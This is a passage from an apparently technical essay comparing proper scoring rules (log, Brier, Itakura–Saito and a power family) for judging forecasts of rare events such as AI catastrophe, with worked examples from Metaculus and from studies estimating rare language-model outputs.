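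A floor can make the log score improper, depending on how it is applied. Suppose the rule raises forecasts below 0.1% to 0.1%, but only when the event happens, and someone believes the probability is 0.2%. If she reports 0.2%, her expected penalty is 0.0144. If she reports zero, her penalty is zero when the event doesn't happen and 6.91 when it does, which averages 0.0138. Reporting zero therefore gives a lower expected penalty, as it does for anyone whose belief lies between zero and about 0.27%. Many estimates of AI catastrophe fall in that range. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to research and forecast events. In *AlphaBet*, they point out that their log score with a floor is not exactly proper over the full range of forecasts, and they used the Brier score for their main experiments.

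Raising the forecast itself to the floor before scoring avoids this. A report of zero then counts as 0.1% whichever way the question resolves, so forecasters can't expect to gain by misreporting their beliefs. But reports of 0.05%, 0.001% and zero all receive the same score, so forecasters have no incentive to report accurately below the floor. The rule is still proper, but no longer strictly proper.

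The choice of floor can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose one of 1,000 questions resolves yes. A forecaster who said zero every time gets an average penalty of 0.0079 with a floor of 0.1% and 0.0138 with a floor of one in a million. A forecaster who said 0.5% every time gets 0.0103 under both. The forecaster who ruled out every event, including the one that happened, therefore scores better under the higher floor and worse under the lower one. Anyone publishing log scores for rare events should also publish the floor.

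A scoring rule can also limit the penalty without clipping. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* describes a two-parameter family of proper rules in which the penalty for a confident mistake is finite. With both parameters at 1, the rule is half the Brier score and the largest penalty is 0.5. With both at one half, the largest penalty is about 1.57. As the parameters approach zero, the rule approaches the log score and the largest penalty grows without limit. Choosing the parameters means deciding how much more to penalize a forecast of "impossible" than one of "very unlikely" if the event happens. Choosing a floor for clipping also involves this decision, but makes it less explicit.

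### How Metaculus does it

The forecasting platform Metaculus bases all its scores on the log score, reversing the sign so that higher is better, and publishes two main versions. According to its *Scores FAQ*, forecasts on yes-or-no questions must lie between 0.1% and 99.9%.

The Baseline score compares a forecast with a 50% guess. It equals 100 × (1 − L/ln 2), where L is the log penalty, so a 50% forecast earns 0 and certainty in the right answer would earn 100. The worst possible score on a yes-or-no question is −897, which goes to a forecaster who gave 0.1% to an event that happened. A forecaster who said 1% would get −564. If the event doesn't happen, the 0.1% forecast earns 99.9 and the 1% forecast earns 98.6.

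The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. If our two forecasters were the only entrants and a catastrophe occurred, the one who said 1% would score +230 and the other −230. If no catastrophe occurred, they would score −0.9 and +0.9.

Metaculus also averages scores over the time a question is open, and if the question resolves early, it scores the remaining time as zero. If a question is due to stay open for 80 years and the event happens after eight, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance throughout would score about −90 instead of −897. Metaculus explains that this keeps the score proper because each day counts as a separate question with the same weight. It also means that forecasters lose fewer points for failing to foresee an early disaster than a late one.

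The 0.1% limit restricts what Metaculus can record about extinction. On its question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, an undated snapshot shows 44 forecasters with a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%. A forecaster who thought the probability was one in 100,000 would have to enter 0.1%, and later readers could not distinguish that forecast from one by somebody who thought it was 0.1%. The limit also excludes some estimates that experts have given, such as the 0.08% that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave for a catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow.

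### The 2022 recommendation

Karger and colleagues recommended log-based scoring for tournaments on existential risk as one of three remedies for unstable forecasts. People tend to give too much weight to a tiny probability when a question draws attention to it and to ignore it otherwise, so their answers are unstable before anyone scores them. The first remedy is to ask forecasters at what death toll they would consider the outcome less than 1% or 0.1% likely, and so on, which lets them choose the cut-off points themselves. The second is to break a compound disaster into a tree of conditional steps, so that forecasters reach a very small number gradually and state the causes they are assuming. The log score suits this second remedy particularly well because splitting a forecast into steps leaves its total penalty unchanged.

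The third remedy is to use the log score, because it is sensitive to accuracy at low probabilities and heavily penalizes false certainty. The first reason holds for probabilities of roughly 0.1% to 10%, the range the tournaments mostly deal with, and gets weaker below that.

Some scholars think underestimating an existential risk is so much worse than overestimating it that scoring rules should penalize underestimates more heavily. Karger and colleagues reject this because an improper rule would confuse forecasters and damage the field's credibility. They want forecasters to report what they believe and policymakers to decide afterwards how much worse one error is than the other. Karger and colleagues think that if policymakers pay attention only to risks above 1%, researchers should educate them and leave the forecasts unchanged.

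That division of labour seems right, but their claim that proper scoring rules treat over- and underestimates symmetrically needs a correction. The Brier score does so for errors measured in percentage points, whereas the log score they recommend penalizes calling a 1% risk 0.1% more than five times as heavily as calling it 1.9%. The log score therefore already includes some of the asymmetry that they wanted to leave to policymakers. This gives forecasters no reason to misreport, because honest forecasts get the best expected score under any strictly proper rule. The asymmetry affects only how inaccurate forecasts rank against each other.

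## Log-odds distance and losses based on ratios

The log score penalizes a tenfold error less for rarer events. Someone who thinks mistaking one in a million for one in ten million is as bad as mistaking 10% for 1% needs a measure that depends only on how many times too high or too low the forecast was.

The simplest measures of this kind are distances. The log-odds distance between a forecast q and the true probability p is

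|ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))|,

which comes to 2.31 for 1% and 0.1%. The log-ratio error, |ln(q/p)|, is simpler and comes to 2.30 for the same pair. Dividing either number by 2.30 gives the error in factors of ten.

The two measures agree near zero but differ elsewhere. Between 50% and 91%, the log-odds distance is again 2.31, but the log-ratio error is only 0.60. The log-ratio error also depends on whether the forecast is for an event or its absence. If two forecasters give a catastrophe probabilities of 1% and 0.1%, they give its absence probabilities of 99% and 99.9%. The log-ratio error for the second pair is 0.009, while the log-odds distance is still 2.31.

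These distances change how large one disagreement looks relative to another. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, the AI ensemble gave a 0.47% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 and 6% by 2050, while the experts gave 0.3% and 2%. The 2050 gap is about 24 times the 2030 gap in percentage points, but about 2.5 times in log-odds (1.14 against 0.45).

Neither distance can score a forecast against what happened. In log-odds, both outcomes are infinitely far from every forecast between 0 and 1. The log-ratio error equals the log score if the event happens, but it is infinite for every nonzero forecast if the event doesn't. Both distances therefore need the true probability or an estimate of it, such as a frequency counted over billions of trials or the median of a trusted panel. Errors in that estimate carry over to the result. If a panel's median is half the true probability, a forecaster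 who is exactly right will appear to be too high by a factor of two.

### Why squared log error rewards low forecasts

Researchers sometimes compare estimates across many levels of rarity by averaging the squared log-ratio error. Wu and Hilton (2024) report this average in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* as a check on their main results and note that it is not a proper scoring rule.

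Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability of a disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. A judge will later work out the true figure and score her by the squared log-ratio error. In 20,000 such cases, the 10,000 with a 1% risk would produce about 100 disasters and the 10,000 with a 0.01% risk about one. That is 101 in 20,000, or 0.505%, which is the probability she should state and be willing to bet at. But her expected penalty is 7.92 if she reports that figure, and falls to its minimum of 5.30 if she reports 0.1%, about a fifth as much.

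This is because her uncertainty affects (ln p − ln q)² through the average of ln p, so her best report is the geometric mean of the possibilities, which for 1% and 0.01% is 0.1%. Under a scoring rule, the expected penalty is linear in p, so only the average of p matters. Neyman's doctoral thesis on reasoning under uncertainty, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives the general result that if the penalty is the expected excess loss of a proper rule, the best report is always the mean.

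The understatement grows with the forecaster's uncertainty. If she were split evenly between 10% and 0.001%, her mean would be 5% and the geometric mean would still be 0.1%, a fiftyfold difference. This is a practical problem because people who are unsure of the risk from AI are often unsure by several factors of ten.

Using the absolute log error instead of its square does not solve the problem. The expected absolute error is smallest at the median. For the forecaster split evenly between 1% and 0.01%, every report from 0.01% to 1% has the same expected error of 2.30, so the rule gives her no reason to choose one over another. If she instead puts 60% weight on the lower figure and 40% on the higher, her best report is 0.01%, although her overall probability is 0.406%.

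The distances still describe well how far an estimate was from a known truth, but they cause trouble when someone chooses or tunes forecasts to do well on them.

### Pooling several forecasts

An analyst who combines several people's forecasts faces the same choice between two averages. At the end of the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the worried group's probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. The arithmetic mean is 10.1%. Averaging the log-odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, gives 1.7%.

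Neyman explains the case for averaging log-odds. Evidence adds up on the log-odds scale, so if all the forecasters started from the same probability, their average log-odds is what a forecaster with that starting point would believe after seeing evidence of average strength. In his example, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, finds nothing, and splits nearly all her probability between the other two. Another expert does the same after looking under the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third. The arithmetic mean gives the third bed only about 50%, while averaging log-odds gives it about 95%, because that method gives more weight to very low probabilities.

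This can also be a weakness. If the sceptical group had said one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would have moved from 10.06% to 10.00%, but the average of log-odds would have dropped from 1.7% to about 0.002%. When log-odds are averaged, a single estimate of zero makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other estimates are.

The case for the arithmetic mean is strongest when one of the forecasts is right and nobody knows which. A single forecaster split between 1% and 0.01% is in this position, and the arithmetic mean is her probability for the event. For a panel, the choice depends on why the low forecasts are low. The case for the arithmetic mean is weaker if the low forecasters have evidence the others lack. But people who forecast AI catastrophe argue mostly from the same public evidence, so a forecast of 0.12% usually reflects a different reading of that evidence, and the arithmetic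 mean seems the safer summary.

Under the log score, the best way to pool forecasts depends on what one treats as the true probability. If it is one of the forecasts, and each is equally likely to be right, the arithmetic mean has the lowest expected excess loss. If it is the pooled figure itself, the geometric mean of the odds gives the panel the lowest total excess loss.

Neither method accounts for forecasters who have separate evidence. Neyman notes that averaging then stays too close to the starting probability, or prior, and that analysts often get better results by pushing the pooled forecast further from it. For rare events, the direction of the push depends on the prior. Suppose two forecasters each say 0.1% after seeing independent evidence. If both started from 0.01%, each found evidence that made the event about ten times more likely, and the combined forecast should be about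 1%. If both started from 50%, each found strong evidence against the event, and the combined forecast should be about one in a million.

### The Itakura–Saito loss

A penalty can depend only on the ratio p/q and still be proper. For the best report to be the mean, the penalty has to be a straight line in p, apart from any term that doesn't contain q. The obvious candidate is p/q, but on its own it falls for ever as q rises, so it needs a second term, b(q), that penalizes high forecasts. The slope of p/q + b(q) is −p/q² + b′(q). For that to be zero at q = p, b′(q) must be 1/q, so b(q) is ln q. Subtracting the penalty for an accurate forecast, 1 + ln p, leaves

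expected excess loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

This formula is named after Fumitada Itakura and Shuzo Saito, who introduced it in 1968 in work on telephone speech. It and its rescaled versions are the only proper losses that depend on p/q alone.

| Size of the error | Forecast too low | Forecast too high |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Tenfold | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| Hundredfold | 94.4 | 3.62 |
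| Thousandfold | 992 | 5.91 |

These penalties are the same whether the true probability is 1% or one in a billion. Wu and Hilton chose the loss because it is proper and because its sensitivity to ratios stops the most probable events from dominating an average. In their example, a forecast of 10⁻¹⁰ for an event with a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ has a squared error of about 10⁻²⁰ but an Itakura–Saito loss of about 206.

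The Itakura–Saito loss penalizes a tenfold underestimate nearly five times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate, and the imbalance is far greater for larger errors. The loss is proper, although Karger and colleagues rejected heavier penalties for underestimating existential risks because they thought these required an improper rule.

### Scoring it against outcomes

Because p/q + ln q is linear in p, replacing p with the outcome o leaves its expected value unchanged. This gives the scoring rule o/q + ln q, which can be computed without knowing the true probability. The rule is proper, but it produces strange numbers.

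| Forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4 | −4.6 |
| 0.1% | 993 | −6.9 |
| One in a million | 999,986 | −13.8 |

Lower scores are better, so each time the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 0.1% gains 2.3 points on one who said 1%. Under the log score, that gain is 0.009. This rule also puts no limit on the gain. A forecaster who says one in a trillion scores −27.6 for every year without the event, and one who says zero scores negative infinity, the best possible score. Only the score when the event occurs can offset these gains.

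An honest forecaster of a 0.1% risk has an expected score of −5.9, but the standard deviation for a single question is about 32. In general the standard deviation is close to 1/√p, so it takes about 1/p questions to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 1. That is 1,000 questions for a 0.1% risk and a million for a one-in-a-million risk.

The noise is worst when a list mixes levels of rarity. Suppose 1,000 events each have a true probability of 1% and another 1,000 each have a true probability of one in a million. Alice gets the first group right but says one in ten million for every event in the second. Bob gets the second group right but says 0.1% for every event in the first. Each is too low by a factor of ten on half the questions, so their expected scores are equal. But in about 999 runs out of 1,000, none of the one-in-a-million events happens, and Alice beats Bob by about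 9,000 points on average. In the remaining run, she loses by about nine million.

In practice, the Itakura–Saito loss is a measure for cases where the true probabilities are known, which is why Wu and Hilton could use it.

### A family of losses

The Brier score, the log score and the Itakura–Saito loss are close relatives. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use a formula that covers all of them, at least approximately:

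expected excess loss = ∫ (t − p) t^(−α) dt, taken from p to q.

The formula integrates over every point t between the true probability and the forecast, multiplying t's distance from the truth by a weight t^(−α). The weight can also be read as how much a decision threshold at t counts. When α = 0, all points have equal weight and the formula gives half the Brier score's excess loss. As α rises, more of the weight lies near zero. At α = 1 the loss is almost the same as the log score's when probabilities are small, because the log score's exact weight is 1/(t(1 − t)). At α = 2 it is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. Every loss in the family is proper.

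When a forecast is off by a given ratio, the loss equals p^(2−α) times a number that depends only on that ratio and α. The table gives this number for tenfold errors and shows how the loss changes for the same tenfold error on an event ten times rarer.

| α | Tenfold too low | Tenfold too high | Same error, event ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Brier) | 0.405 | 40.5 | Loss falls 100-fold |
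| 1 (roughly the log score) | 1.40 | 6.70 | Loss falls 10-fold |
| 1.5 (equal-ratio) | 2.96 | 2.96 | Loss falls about 3-fold |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito) | 6.70 | 1.40 | Loss stays the same |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.405 | Loss rises 10-fold |

At 1.5, overestimating and underestimating by the same factor give equal losses. Below 1.5, overestimating gives the larger loss, and above it, underestimating does. The log score and the Itakura–Saito loss have the same two numbers in opposite columns.

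The table also shows a trade-off: the loss that penalizes equal ratios equally in both directions (α = 1.5) still shrinks as events get rarer, while the loss that doesn't shrink (α = 2) penalizes them unequally. Parulekar and Liu try to avoid this trade-off by multiplying each event's loss by p^(α−2) before averaging, which cancels the dependence on rarity. They argue that the weighting gives forecasters no reason to misstate their estimates, because the weight does not depend on the forecast.

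That is right for someone who knows p but not for someone who is unsure of it. For the forecaster split evenly between 1% and 0.01%, α = 1.5 gives a weight of 1/√p, so 0.01% counts ten times as much as 1%. Her best report is then 0.1%, the same as under squared log error. The weighted loss rewards the mean only at α = 2, where every event has weight 1. The weighting is harmless for scoring a fixed set of estimates against known truths, but tuning a method to do well under it would train the method to guess low when unsure.

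### Forecasts of zero

Every loss in the family with α of 1 or more can become infinite when the forecast is zero, just as the log score does. Parulekar and Liu prevent this by changing the weight to (t + ε)^(−α) for a tiny positive ε. The change keeps the loss proper and is equivalent to adding ε to both the forecast and the true probability before applying the original formula.

The penalty for a forecast of zero then depends mostly on ε. Suppose the true probability is 0.1%, the forecast is zero and α is 2. The loss is about 95 with ε at one in 100,000 and about 993 with ε at one in a million. A larger ε reduces the penalty for zeros, but it also distorts the penalties for ordinary errors. For the same event, a forecast of 0.01% has a loss of 6.70 without ε, 6.62 with ε at one in a million and 5.96 with ε at one in 100,000. Parulekar and Liu's rule of thumb sets ε at a hundredth of the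 smallest true probability in the data, divided by the largest error factor of interest.

They also suggest an α of 1.5 for an unbiased comparison of methods, 1.7 to 2.2 for overseeing a product's safety, and 3 to 6, with extra weight on the rarest events, for a "catastrophic-risk audit". The penalty for a tenfold underestimate is 100 times that for a tenfold overestimate at α = 3, about 1,750 times at α = 4, and about 350,000 times at α = 6. Near α = 6, a forecaster who said 50% for every risk would score better than most careful forecasters who were sometimes a little low. An auditor who wants that kind of caution would do better to ask for accurate forecasts and build the caution into the decision.

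### Language models as a test bed

Researchers can measure some tiny probabilities in language models, which they can't do when forecasting catastrophes. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and for a given input some token is its top choice. If the inputs are random, each token has some probability of being the top choice, and for many tokens that probability is tiny. Researchers can find it by brute force and then check how well a method that needs less computation estimates it.

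Wu and Hilton did this with three small models of one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and jumbled English words. For each kind, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and counted how often each token was the model's top prediction. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. For hexadecimal strings, the two larger models had fewer than 256 such tokens, so Wu and Hilton used all of them. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. With so few runs, counting occurrences would almost always give an estimate of zero.

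Wu and Hilton compared four methods, two based on more efficient sampling and two that extrapolate from the model's internal activity. As a baseline, they used the best single estimate for all the tokens in a group. Several methods often returned zero, which has an infinite Itakura–Saito loss, so they replaced every method's estimate x with ax^c + b before scoring it. For each token, they chose a, b and c to minimize the loss on the other tokens.

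In the four-layer model, the average Itakura–Saito loss was 1.48 for the best sampling method, 1.92 for the other sampling method, 2.16 for the better extrapolation method, 2.48 for the simpler one and 2.62 for the constant guess. A single estimate would get a loss of 1.48 if it were about 3.8 times too low or about 11 times too high. Under squared log error, the best method scored 2.81 and the constant guess 6.98, or typical errors of about fivefold and fourteenfold. All five ranked in the same order under both measures in each of the three models, and Wu and Hilton describe the results as qualitatively identical.

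So the choice of loss made no difference to the ranking there. One reason is that the fitted curve corrected methods that were always too high or always too low before the loss was applied. The remaining differences were mainly in how scattered the estimates were, so penalizing underestimates and overestimates differently had little effect.

Parulekar and Liu object that the fitted curve uses the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application. They used the same models, kinds of input and reference probabilities, but left the estimates unadjusted and used the shifted loss to handle zeros. They compared their new splitting method, which estimates a tiny probability as a product of several larger ones, with Wu and Hilton's two sampling methods and better extrapolation method. The table gives the average losses for the two leading methods.

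| Model | Extrapolation, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Extrapolation, α = 2 | Splitting, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.87 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

At α = 1.5, the splitting method does clearly better in two of the models, and the two methods are almost level in the third. At α = 2, the extrapolation method does better in all three, by a factor of 5 to 85. Under squared log error, the splitting method does better in every model.

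The extrapolation method tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting method's estimates are centred closer to the truth but are more scattered, and some are far too low. The Itakura–Saito loss is 5.9 for a thousandfold overestimate and 992 for a thousandfold underestimate, so a few very low estimates can largely determine the average. In the two-layer model, hexadecimal strings are one of the eight kinds of input but account for about nine tenths of each method's average loss at α = 2.

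Which ranking to use depends on the reader's purpose. The splitting method suits someone who wants the estimate that is usually closer, and the extrapolation method suits someone who mainly fears being told that a real danger is negligible. The Itakura–Saito loss also favors a forecaster who exaggerates risks, and a reader who sees only her average score will not know that this is why it is good.

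The sampling methods' ranking depends heavily on how zeros are treated. They came first in Wu and Hilton's comparison and last in Parulekar and Liu's, where their average losses were in the hundreds at α = 1.5 and ranged from about 84,000 to more than 500,000 at α = 2. Most of the difference comes from leaving the zeros in place, although Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the extrapolation method's code, which improved its results. When they varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the two leading methods kept the same order at almost every value, but the sampling methods' losses fell steeply as ε grew.

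Even in this setting, the "true" probability is an estimate. A token with a probability of one in a billion is the model's top output only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%. That is small compared with the methods' errors, which are often tenfold or more, but it affects close comparisons. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest occurrences, the splitting method no longer beat the extrapolation method in every model at α = 1.5, because its advantage came from the rarer tokens. For the most common tokens (at least 2,000 occurrences), the extrapolation method did better in the two-layer and four-layer models.

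### Errors in factors of ten

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the absolute log error for a more practical problem. A company can test a language model on perhaps a thousand queries before releasing it to users who will send billions. Jones and colleagues tried to predict, from 100 to 1,000 test queries, the highest probability of an undesired output for any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. They compared a method designed for extreme values with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the test results on a transformed scale.

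| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell-curve method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any one query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one undesired output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

These are average absolute log errors in base 10, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten. Multiplying by 2.30 converts them to natural logarithms. An average of 1.7 corresponds to an error of a factor of about 50, and 2.4 to a factor of about 250.

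Jones and colleagues also report the plain absolute error, because the log error shows differences between small probabilities and the plain error shows differences between large ones. For the highest probability of any one query, the average plain error was under 0.02 for both methods, so both look nearly perfect on the percentage scale, although one was typically off by a factor of 50 and the other by a factor of 250.

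Very different distributions of errors can also have the same average log error. The extreme-value method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the 72% and the average log error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by a typical factor of at least 3,000.

Jones and colleagues also counted how often each method underestimated. The extreme-value method was too low 34% of the time and the bell-curve method 72% of the time. The researchers treat both figures as signs of bias, since an unbiased method should be too low half the time. That standard is right for a method that aims at the median, which is also what absolute log error rewards. A method that aims at the mean should be too high more often than not, because a few large values pull the mean up. If the goal is to estimate how much harm to expect, being too low only 34% of the time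 may not be a fault.

### Break-even rates for 1% and 0.1%

Each loss has a break-even rate for our two forecasters. If the true rate is above it, the forecaster who says 1% gets the better expected score. In the power family, the break-even rate between two forecasts is the average value of t between them, weighted by t^(−α). A larger α puts more weight near zero, which lowers the break-even rate. At α = 0 it is the arithmetic mean of the two forecasts, and at α = 1.5 it is their geometric mean. The log-odds distance has almost the same break-even rate as the equal-ratio loss, about 0.32%.

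All the measures rank the 1% and 0.1% forecasts in the same order when the true rate is above 0.55% or below 0.26%. Some estimates of AI catastrophe fall between those figures, including the experts' 0.3% by 2030. If 0.3% is the true probability, the Itakura–Saito loss ranks the 1% forecast first, and the other three rank the 0.1% forecast first. The last column of the table gives the number of non-occurrences needed to cancel the 1% forecaster's advantage from one occurrence.

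| Loss | Break-even rate | Non-occurrences that offset one occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.55% | 181 |
| Log score | 0.39% | 254 |
| Equal-ratio loss (α = 1.5) | 0.32% | 315 |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 0.26% | 390 |

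## When the difference between 1% and 0.1% changes a decision

The break-even rate between forecasts of 1% and 0.1% ranges from 0.26% to 0.55% depending on the measure, and nothing in the measures themselves favors one figure over another. But people usually want a forecast to help them make a decision, and they can work out how bad each mistake would be.

If a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss of L, someone who believes the forecast q expects to lose qL without it. Buying it therefore pays if qL is greater than C, or equivalently if q is greater than the decision threshold, C/L. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this setup to a 1922 paper by Angstrom.

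If the loss is $1 trillion and the safeguard costs $5 billion, the safeguard is worth buying when the probability of the loss is above 0.5%. Someone who trusts the 1% forecast buys it, and someone who trusts the 0.1% forecast doesn't. If the true probability is 1%, going without the safeguard saves $5 billion but carries an expected loss of $10 billion, so trusting the 0.1% forecast costs $5 billion in expectation. If the true probability is 0.1%, the buyer spends $5 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion, so trusting the 1% forecast costs $4 billion. The table repeats the calculation for other prices.

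| Price of the safeguard | Threshold | Who buys | Cost of saying 0.1% when 1% is right | Cost of saying 1% when 0.1% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 0.05% | Both | 0 | 0 |
| $2 billion | 0.2% | Only the 1% forecaster | $8 billion | $1 billion |
| $5 billion | 0.5% | Only the 1% forecaster | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| $9 billion | 0.9% | Only the 1% forecaster | $1 billion | $8 billion |
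| $20 billion | 2% | Neither | 0 | 0 |

The forecasts lead to different choices only if the threshold lies between 0.1% and 1%, which here means the safeguard costs between $1 billion and $10 billion. Within that range, wrongly relying on the low forecast is the worse mistake when the price is near $1 billion, and wrongly relying on the high forecast is worse when it is near $10 billion.

Finding out which forecast is right can be worth a lot when the safeguard's cost falls inside the range. A person who thinks 1% and 0.1% are equally likely to be right should forecast 0.55% and buy the $5 billion safeguard. If she could learn the true figure first, she would skip the purchase half the time and save an expected $4 billion each time, so the information is worth up to $2 billion. If the safeguard cost $0.5 billion, the information would be worth nothing because she would buy the safeguard either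 way.

Most safeguards remove only a fraction r of a risk, which raises the threshold to C/(rL). A $1 billion measure that removes a fifth of the risk has the same 0.5% threshold as a $5 billion measure that removes all of it. A $5 billion measure that removes a tenth has a threshold of 5%, so neither forecaster would buy it. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) notes that regulators would ideally know how much each possible rule would lower the probability of disaster. Because that depends heavily on the details of the rule, he settles for forecasts of what happens if development continues as planned. Such a forecast can show that some action is needed, but not which one.

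The choice of method also doesn't matter to a decision when the competing estimates fall on the same side of its threshold. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) compares formulas for combining two probabilities. For reports of 30% and 80%, the formulas give results from 55% to 86%, but four of them lead to the same decision at a threshold of 50%. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the two ways of averaging the worried and sceptical groups gave 10.1% and 1.7%, and someone considering the $5 billion safeguard would buy it on either figure.

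### Scoring rules as averages over decisions

Forecasters seldom know which safeguard their readers will consider. In 1989, M. J. Schervish showed that a proper scoring rule averages the losses from mistaken decisions over many possible thresholds. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, develops the result from an everyday choice.

Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If the day is dry, taking it makes her 2 units worse off than leaving it at home. If it rains, leaving it at home makes her 3 units worse off than taking it. She should take it if the probability of rain is above 2/(2 + 3) = 2/5. The same calculation applies to the safeguard. A needless purchase wastes C, and failing to buy it when the disaster comes loses L − C, so it is worth buying if the probability of disaster is above C/(C + (L − C)) = C/L.

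For a general threshold t, Levinstein picks units in which the two losses add up to 1, so the loss from acting needlessly is t and the loss from failing to act is 1 − t. These losses define a scoring rule in which a forecast above t gets a penalty of t if the event doesn't happen, a forecast of t or less gets 1 − t if it does, and all other cases get zero. The rule is proper because an honest report puts the forecaster on the side of t where she expects to lose less. It is not strictly proper because, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes, it scores all forecasts on the same side of t identically.

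Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that turn out right, is the same as this rule with t at 50%, so it treats forecasts of 0.1%, 1% and 49% alike. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

The last step is to give each threshold a weight m(t) and add up the penalties:

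penalty if the event happens = ∫ (1 − t) m(t) dt, taken from q to 1

penalty if it does not = ∫ t m(t) dt, taken from 0 to q.

Apart from a few unimportant exceptions, every proper rule for yes-or-no events has this form. Levinstein interprets the weight at t as the chance that the forecaster will face a decision with threshold t, multiplied by how much is at stake in that decision. The rule is strictly proper if no range of thresholds has zero weight.

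The expected excess loss counts only the thresholds between p and q, because at any other threshold the forecast and the truth lead to the same decision. At a threshold t between them, the excess loss is the distance from t to p. The integral that defines the power family of losses is a weighted sum of these distances, with a power of t as one possible choice of weight.

The Brier score weights all thresholds t from 0 to 1 equally. The log score weights them by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is uniform in log-odds, and the Itakura–Saito loss weights them by 1/t², which concentrates the weight near zero. So the range from 0.1% to 1% gets a tenth as much weight as the range from 1% to 10% under the Brier score, about the same weight under the log score, and ten times as much under the Itakura–Saito loss.

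For a fixed $1 trillion loss, using the Brier score amounts to assuming that the safeguard's price is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $1 trillion. The price would then fall between $1 billion and $10 billion less than 1% of the time, and estimating the risk at 0.1% when it is really 1% would cost $40.5 million on average. If the price were certain to fall in that range, with every amount equally likely, the same mistake would cost $4.5 billion on average.

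The log score corresponds to safeguard prices that are spread evenly over factors of ten, so that a safeguard is about as likely to cost between $1 billion and $10 billion as between $10 billion and $100 billion. That seems to better describe governments' options for dealing with a large risk, which range from funding a research programme to halting an industry. The Itakura–Saito weights correspond to safeguards that all cost about the same but prevent losses spread evenly over factors of ten, so lower thresholds go with larger losses.

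None of these spreads will match a real person's decisions exactly. Levinstein considers the chance that his house burns down in the next year. He would pay a good deal for insurance at 1% but not at 0.01%, so near zero his losses behave much like the log score. But he would act the same at one in a million as at one in ten million, so the weight should fall away below some probability. That probability would be much lower for a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity than for a house fire.

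If the relevant thresholds are roughly known, a score can ignore the others. In medicine, Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that the Brier score averages over thresholds no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues respond with versions of the Brier and log scores that cover only a chosen range, such as 5% to 20%. For the Brier score, this is equivalent to moving any forecast outside the range to its nearest end and then scoring as usual. With a range of 0.1% to 1%, forecasts of 50% and 60% both count as 1%. This removes the large errors on ordinary questions that otherwise dominate an average Brier score, but it also gives forecasts of 1% and 20% the same score.

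### Rankings that change with the rule

Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, tested how much a scoring rule's weights affect the ranking of real forecasters. They used data from ten members of the public who had answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions on a website for forecasting world events, such as changes of leader and new conflicts between countries. The correlation between the forecasters' rankings under the Brier score and under the log score was only 0.15. One person came third under the Brier score but last under the log score, after making extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. The person who came first under the log score was fourth under the Brier score.

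These two rules ranked Bickel's students in almost the same order, but he had over a thousand of them. With ten people and 21 questions, luck matters much more, and a few wrong extreme forecasts can determine the ranking under the log rule. The low correlation therefore doesn't show which rule better identified the skilled forecasters.

In their larger comparison, Merkle and Steyvers compared the crowd's average forecast with those of 624 people who had each answered at least eight questions. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them, or 83%. They then tried other rules from the two-parameter family that appears in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, whose parameters set how much weight low and high thresholds get. Under a rule that favours low thresholds, the average beat only 333 people, or 53%. They explain that the average was good at predicting that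 nothing would change but made some bad forecasts when something did. Individuals predicted change more often, and this rule heavily penalizes failing to predict a change that happens.

This raises doubts about surveys of AI risk, which usually report a panel's median or mean as their best estimate. The evidence is limited, though, because the rule's weights centre on thresholds of about 10%, well above 1%. The rule also gives nearly equal scores to all forecasts above 70%, so some of the change may come from its failure to distinguish between forecasters in that range.

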